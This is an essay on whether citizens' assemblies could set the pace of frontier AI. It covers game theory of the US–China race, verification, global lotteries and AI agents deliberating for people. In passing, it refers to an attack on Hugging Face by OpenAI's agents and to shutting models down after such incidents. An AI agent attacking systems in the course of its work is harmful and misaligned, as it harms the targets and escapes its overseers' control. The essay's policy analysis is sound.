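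A few experiments have tested whether politicians respond to information about public opinion. In 2008 Butler and Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending plan and sent the local results to a randomly chosen half of the state's 70 representatives. Those who received them were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Kalla and Porter (2021) offered 2,346 American legislators a website showing their constituents' views, but only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought. Together, these studies suggest that information about public opinion can change votes if it reaches legislators just before a specific decision, but that many won't look for it otherwise.

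None of these studies was about AI, and no one has published a causal estimate of how much public opinion has affected any AI law. Even with many state bills to compare, finding that states with more worried voters pass stricter laws wouldn't show that public opinion was the cause, because those states may also have stronger unions and more Democratic legislators. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face doesn't help either, because it makes news in all 50 states at once and leaves no unexposed states for comparison.

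## Could a citizens' assembly help set the pace of AI development?

A citizens' assembly could help decide how much risk from AI the public will accept. It is much less certain that it could persuade rival governments to slow down together. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, think it could. Together with Andrew Sorota, they had already argued for governing AI through lotteries in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Their newer proposal, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), appeared 11 days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Its argument is roughly this:

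1. AI companies can't simply agree to slow down, because the US and China each fear that the other would use the time to get ahead.
2. Each country would still do better if both slowed down than if it raced ahead alone.
3. What each lacks is assurance that the other will hold back.
4. Assurance requires verification and a witness that every side believes.
5. Independent evaluators inside the companies could provide some verification, but a rival government won't trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own limits.
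6. A citizens' assembly that represented humanity, and was independent of the companies and of national governments, could be the witness.

The doubtful parts are whether governments really prefer a shared slowdown, and whether they would believe an assembly.

### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", a problem in game theory that comes from a parable by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. The stag represents progress slow enough for researchers to make it safe, and the hare represents the lead that one country or company gets by racing on alone.

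Here is an example with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is the US's payoff and the second is China's.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two of these outcomes are stable. If both countries hold back, either would fall from 4 to 3 by racing, and if both race, either would fall from 2 to 0 by holding back alone. The same governments, with the same goals, could therefore end up in either situation, depending on what they expect of each other.

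Suppose the US thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to the US, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is better if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which is true when *p* is above two-thirds.

The companies are in a similar race with one another. Landemore and Tang point out that "if we slow down, China wins" is the main American argument against binding rules, so ending the international race would remove that excuse. But trust is harder when more companies are involved. If a company has five rivals and each is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five will is about 59% (0.9⁵).

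### Do governments want the stag?

If racing alone were worth 5 in the table instead of 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would then do better by racing, whatever the other did, so even complete trust wouldn't produce a slowdown. Landemore and Tang reject this version because a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included", but that is a good reason only for a government that believes in the danger.

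The American government may not believe in the danger. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) recounts that Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated. A president who thinks so will expect the United States to benefit from leading in AI without suffering a disaster. Even Amodei, who believes in the danger, wrote that companies in democracies could slow down only as far as America's lead over China allowed.

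A government can also believe in the danger and still value the lead highly. If racing alone is worth 3.9, the US will hold back only if it is more than 95% sure that China will too. An assembly might lower the value leaders put on a lead by convincing them that the danger is real, but another serious incident would probably lower it more.

### Would an assembly change what governments expect?

Suppose the US thinks there is a 50% chance that China will hold back, and a global assembly then calls for a slower pace. Members who are independent of Beijing would be just as likely to call for this if China were planning to race. The US therefore learns nothing about China's plans from the recommendation and should keep its estimate at 50%. The assembly would be a fair judge because it is independent, but for the same reason its recommendations would be poor evidence of what either government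 will do.

A report from inspectors could change the figure. Suppose inspectors would report that China was complying 90% of the time if it was, and 20% of the time if it was cheating. After such a report, the chance that China was holding back would be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%,

which is enough for the US to hold back too.

But a report like this is useful only to a government that trusts the inspectors. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong says that China can't separate an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. The US government is not much reassured by safety pledges that no outsider has checked. An assembly might help by choosing the evaluators or setting the limits they apply. But its members couldn't inspect a data centre, so each government would want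 to know who had advised them.

An assembly could also make racing politically damaging. If that lowered the value of racing alone from 3 to 2, the US would need to be only 50% sure that China would slow down too. However, most Americans told pollsters in September that companies should stop or slow down, and Trump continued to oppose a slowdown. It isn't obvious why he would pay more attention to an assembly made up mostly of foreigners.

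The most plausible contribution of a citizens' assembly is to propose a specific pace. Two governments that both want to slow down may disagree about how much, and a public proposal makes it easier to agree because each knows the other has seen it. Such a proposal would fill a gap. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they have no common benchmark.

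### A world assembly on food

The nearest working model is the Global Citizens' Assembly, which was due to spend early 2026 discussing food and climate change. *The Civic Assembly*, the assembly's own account, describes how the organisers planned to choose 105 members from around the world. In September 2025 an algorithm picked random points on the map, favouring places where more people live. The organisers capped the number from any one country, required at least 60 countries and gave slightly more seats to the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Local organisations near each point would each recruit five to ten candidates. A second algorithm would then choose one person per point, so that the group resembled the world's population in traits such as gender, age and education.

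Members were scheduled to spend 42 hours together online, in 14 sessions between 17 January and 14 March. That is about as long as members of the Snohomish County assembly spent, but the members of this assembly lived in different time zones and many needed translation. They worked in groups by time zone, each with a facilitator and a note-taker, and a local host supported each member.

This method makes a world lottery practical, but the local organisations strongly influence who enters it. They will tend to recruit people they know, and the second algorithm can choose only from those 525 to 1,050 candidates. Even a random sample of 105 people would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so a narrow vote would be weak evidence of what humanity wants.

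Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the Global Citizens' Assembly planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026, but it took up food instead. The governments they named as backers were Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, none of which is home to a leading AI developer. Brazil does have a stake in food as a major producer, and it wanted citizens to have a role in the UN climate talks. An assembly on the pace of AI would need a similar sponsor in the US or Chinese government.

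### Other ways to give the public a say

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to connect deliberation around the world to international meetings. Its organisers made their case to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. According to Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, they want leaders to create "docking points", places in the official process where leaders must hear and consider the results of public deliberation. They also want funders to pay for local assemblies and for links between them and global bodies, and practitioners to share good briefing material.

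Davies also claims that public participation cuts through "geopolitical and corporate gridlock". Past assemblies give little support for that, since authorities tend not to adopt proposals that are expensive or challenge existing policy. The Track has made some practical progress. Citizens' Track on AI lists recommendations published in July for the next Global Dialogue, and workshops in September to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The Track would give an assembly on the pace of AI somewhere to send its conclusions, but no one would have to follow them.

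Kevin Frazier's proposal would give AI companies a stronger incentive to comply. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three constitutions for AI models from drafts by AI companies, research groups and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Companies could refuse, but Frazier expects few to give up the contracts.

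This doesn't require China's agreement or a new treaty, because a government can decide what it buys. It doesn't control the pace of AI, though, because a constitution covers how a model behaves, not when a company may build a stronger one. The government could use the same contracts to enforce a waiting period the council had chosen, but a company that thought it was close to AGI might well decide that federal contracts weren't worth the delay.

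Stefaan Verhulst, who studies data governance, and Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies, argue for local engagement instead. Local panels have advantages because their members know the schools and hospitals that use AI, a council can reply within months, and people can see whether anything changed. A town can't set the pace of frontier AI, but it can refuse a data centre. Americans' opposition to data centres in their own areas grew sharply in the first half of 2026. If enough towns refused, development might slow a little, though companies would probably build somewhere else.

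A group of governments could also act without an assembly. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests giving such a body some power by making market access depend on meeting its standards. To help with verification, AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* proposes reprogrammable hardware mechanisms that could limit the size of a training run, or require safety tests before a company developed a model above a certain size. If these worked, each side could check the other without trusting a witness, but someone would still have to decide how large a training run the public should accept.

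### Which decisions suit an assembly?

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides an assembly's possible work into four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to saying what society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials have to choose the response, but an assembly could decide beforehand what they are allowed to do.

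This answers much of the objection that ordinary people don't know enough about AI. An assembly could decide whether, and for how long, officials may shut down a company's models after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and who must approve the shutdown. It wouldn't have to find out why the agents attacked.

Values and technical facts are harder to separate when the question is how fast AI should develop. Suppose an assembly decided that companies must not build a model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Nobody can measure that chance. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI will end humanity within 30 years, according to the Korea Times, and other experts put it far lower. Someone would have to turn the 1% limit into a pass-or-fail test, and that person would have at least as much influence on the pace as the assembly. To reduce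 this problem, the assembly could ask experts to propose several tests and explain what each would catch and miss, then choose among them.

### Enforcement and China

Landemore accepts that no court would enforce a global assembly's conclusions. In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. Many forecasts put the arrival of AGI much sooner than that. She also suggests that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable terms for chips and computing power. That might work on a small country, but the US has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times, so other countries would struggle to deny it anything it needed.

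A mini-public also usually disbands once it has reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation, and should look at lasting publics and how they shape what people do together. Unions and political parties are examples. They can punish a politician at the next election for ignoring them, but 105 people who have gone home to 60 countries can't. In California, unions that tried again after a veto did much to bring about the "No Robo Bosses" law.

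A lottery in proportion to population would give China about 18 of 105 seats, before any cap, and the US about four. To fill China's seats, organisers would need local partners who could recruit people freely, and members would need to be able to criticise their own government's policy. The US government might reasonably doubt that either condition would be met. If the organisers left China out, the Chinese government would have no reason to accept the assembly as a witness.

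Food and climate are easier subjects for this because neither government sees them mainly as a military contest. Even ordinary diplomacy on AI is fragile. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced a new US–China dialogue on AI safety as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. The two governments did agree in November 2024 not to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. They needed no assembly for that, but they also gave up very little, since neither wanted to hand over those decisions. Slowing AI development would require both to give up much more.

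As a partial solution, each country could hold its own assembly on the same question, with the same briefing. Neither government would have to listen to foreigners, and similar answers would give both some political cover to negotiate. But this would do little to convince the US government that the Chinese members had spoken freely.

### Can an assembly keep up?

The Global Citizens' Assembly's timetable allowed about six months from the first lottery to the last session. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8-fold in six months and eightfold in a year. If experts briefed members on AI that could do a week's work, AI would be able to do nearly three weeks' work by the time the members reported.

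An assembly's recommendation about a particular model would probably be out of date in six months, but a judgement that no company should take a serious risk with everyone's lives would not.

An assembly can also write rules that depend on a trigger. For example, it might decide that once evaluators find a model able to do a task that takes a person a working month, companies must stop training stronger models until that one passes certain safety tests. If the best models can do a working week's task today, and that length doubles every four months, they will reach a month in two doublings, or eight months. A six-month assembly would finish two months before then. If the doubling time fell to two months, the models would reach the trigger in four months, two months before the assembly finished.

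A trigger needs a measurement that companies can't easily avoid, so inspectors would have to test unreleased models too. Task length may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a model could be dangerous at hacking well before it could do a month of ordinary office work. An assembly could set several triggers and ask to meet again if experts found that one was badly chosen.

A standing panel would save most of the time that organisers spend on recruitment. The 2026 assembly was to deliberate for only eight weeks of its six months, and in eight weeks task length would grow about 1.4-fold at the same doubling rate. Frazier's council uses this idea: the US government's AI standards centre could call members back to amend a constitution when AI's abilities changed. Two-year terms may be too long, though. Task length would grow 64-fold over a term, so members would need regular new briefings.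 Lobbyists would also know who the members were for two years, and members would gradually become less like the people they were chosen to resemble. Replacing a quarter of them every six months would help with that.

Taiwan has no standing panel, but its officials already know how to run an assembly quickly. Tang says that members of the 2024 assembly on scam advertising talked in groups of ten, and anyone with an idea had to persuade the other nine before it could go further. An AI model then combined the proposals from 44 groups. Tang reports that 85% of the members agreed with the result, that the rest said they could live with it, and that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. The new law on platforms probably caused most of that drop, and the figures come from Tang, who was the minister in charge. Tang also says that Taiwan now holds an assembly for each category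 of AI risk. A single government can work that quickly on a domestic problem, but the organizers of a global assembly would first have to persuade several governments to take part.

### Who would run it?

Landemore's essay of August 2026 puts speed first. Her plan has three tiers, and the slower ones would correct or replace the results of the faster ones:

1. AI chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months.
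2. People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible, and a final global assembly approves, changes or replaces the earlier text.

Collecting views this quickly would depend on the few companies whose chatbots have that many users, so the companies building frontier AI would also collect and summarise the public's views on it. Those companies have an interest in the answers, above all on whether they should slow down. A summary can favour them without anyone lying if it treats "stop" as a less constructive answer than a suggestion about privacy.

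Landemore acknowledges several of these weaknesses. She describes an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Some were more secular or individualist than those of any society. She suggests having models from several companies debate one another so that people can see where they differ, and she wants the UN to convene the last stage so that the companies don't control the process. But several models can share a bias, particularly when all their makers would lose money from the same recommendation. It would be safer to have independent researchers write the first summary from the raw answers.

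The September proposal with Tang is stricter because it requires independence from both the companies and national governments. That leaves open who would pay. A foundation could, but it might have its own view on how fast AI should develop, as the Future of Life Institute does. Independence would be more credible if several funders with opposing views paid equal shares and none of them could choose the question or the witnesses.

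### Can AI stand in for the public?

AI agents could deliberate in minutes, which would remove the speed problem if people accepted the result. In November 2026 a team at Google DeepMind tested agents that each represent one person. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent interviews a person and then debates with other people's agents, while a separate AI model drafts the policy.

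In one experiment, 746 people had to divide a budget among priorities for AI safety. Each person went through three versions. In one, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. In another, an AI agent spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, they joined the discussion themselves. People preferred having an agent to the single AI, but most preferred to take part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the other two versions. For example, if people had rated the single AI at 5 and taking part at 6, they would have rated the agents at 5.68. In ratings of fairness, the agents closed 82% of the gap.

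These results are encouraging for the use of AI agents, but the experiment can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly, because even the people who took part in person were talking to four AI agents rather than to other people. Participants also changed their views more when they joined in themselves. Changing one's mind after hearing good reasons is much of the point of deliberation, and an agent that faithfully repeats what someone thought beforehand won't do this.

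The team also ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people to see what gave an agent influence, which they measured by how closely the final budget matched what the agent's simulated person wanted. If that person wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the match would be 80%, because one-fifth of the money would have to move to turn one budget into the other. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on the model Claude Opus 5 also did better. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, would therefore get more of what they wanted.

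In another 1,000 discussions, agents wrote policies in ordinary language on how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. Real people disagree widely about how fast AI should be developed, so a process that reaches agreement this easily would probably hide the disagreement that a government most needs to know about.

Even a perfect simulation would only predict what people would say. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask, partly because the patient has a right to refuse for reasons the doctor didn't expect. The same applies when a government or company imposes a risk on everyone. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a critique by Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels of simulations that replace real participation.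 DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* adds that taking part strengthens people's abilities as citizens, a benefit they don't get when an agent takes part for them.

An agent comes closer to being a real representative if the person it represents can supervise it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes Habermolt, a debate system in which users can read what their agent said and correct it at any time. Tang became one of its most active users. But few people would read every argument their agent made about AI policy, so not correcting an agent is weak evidence of agreeing with it.

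Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say rather than replace them. Organisers could run a simulated assembly the week before a real one to find confusing questions and arguments missing from the briefing. That would save the members some time, and they would still make the decision.
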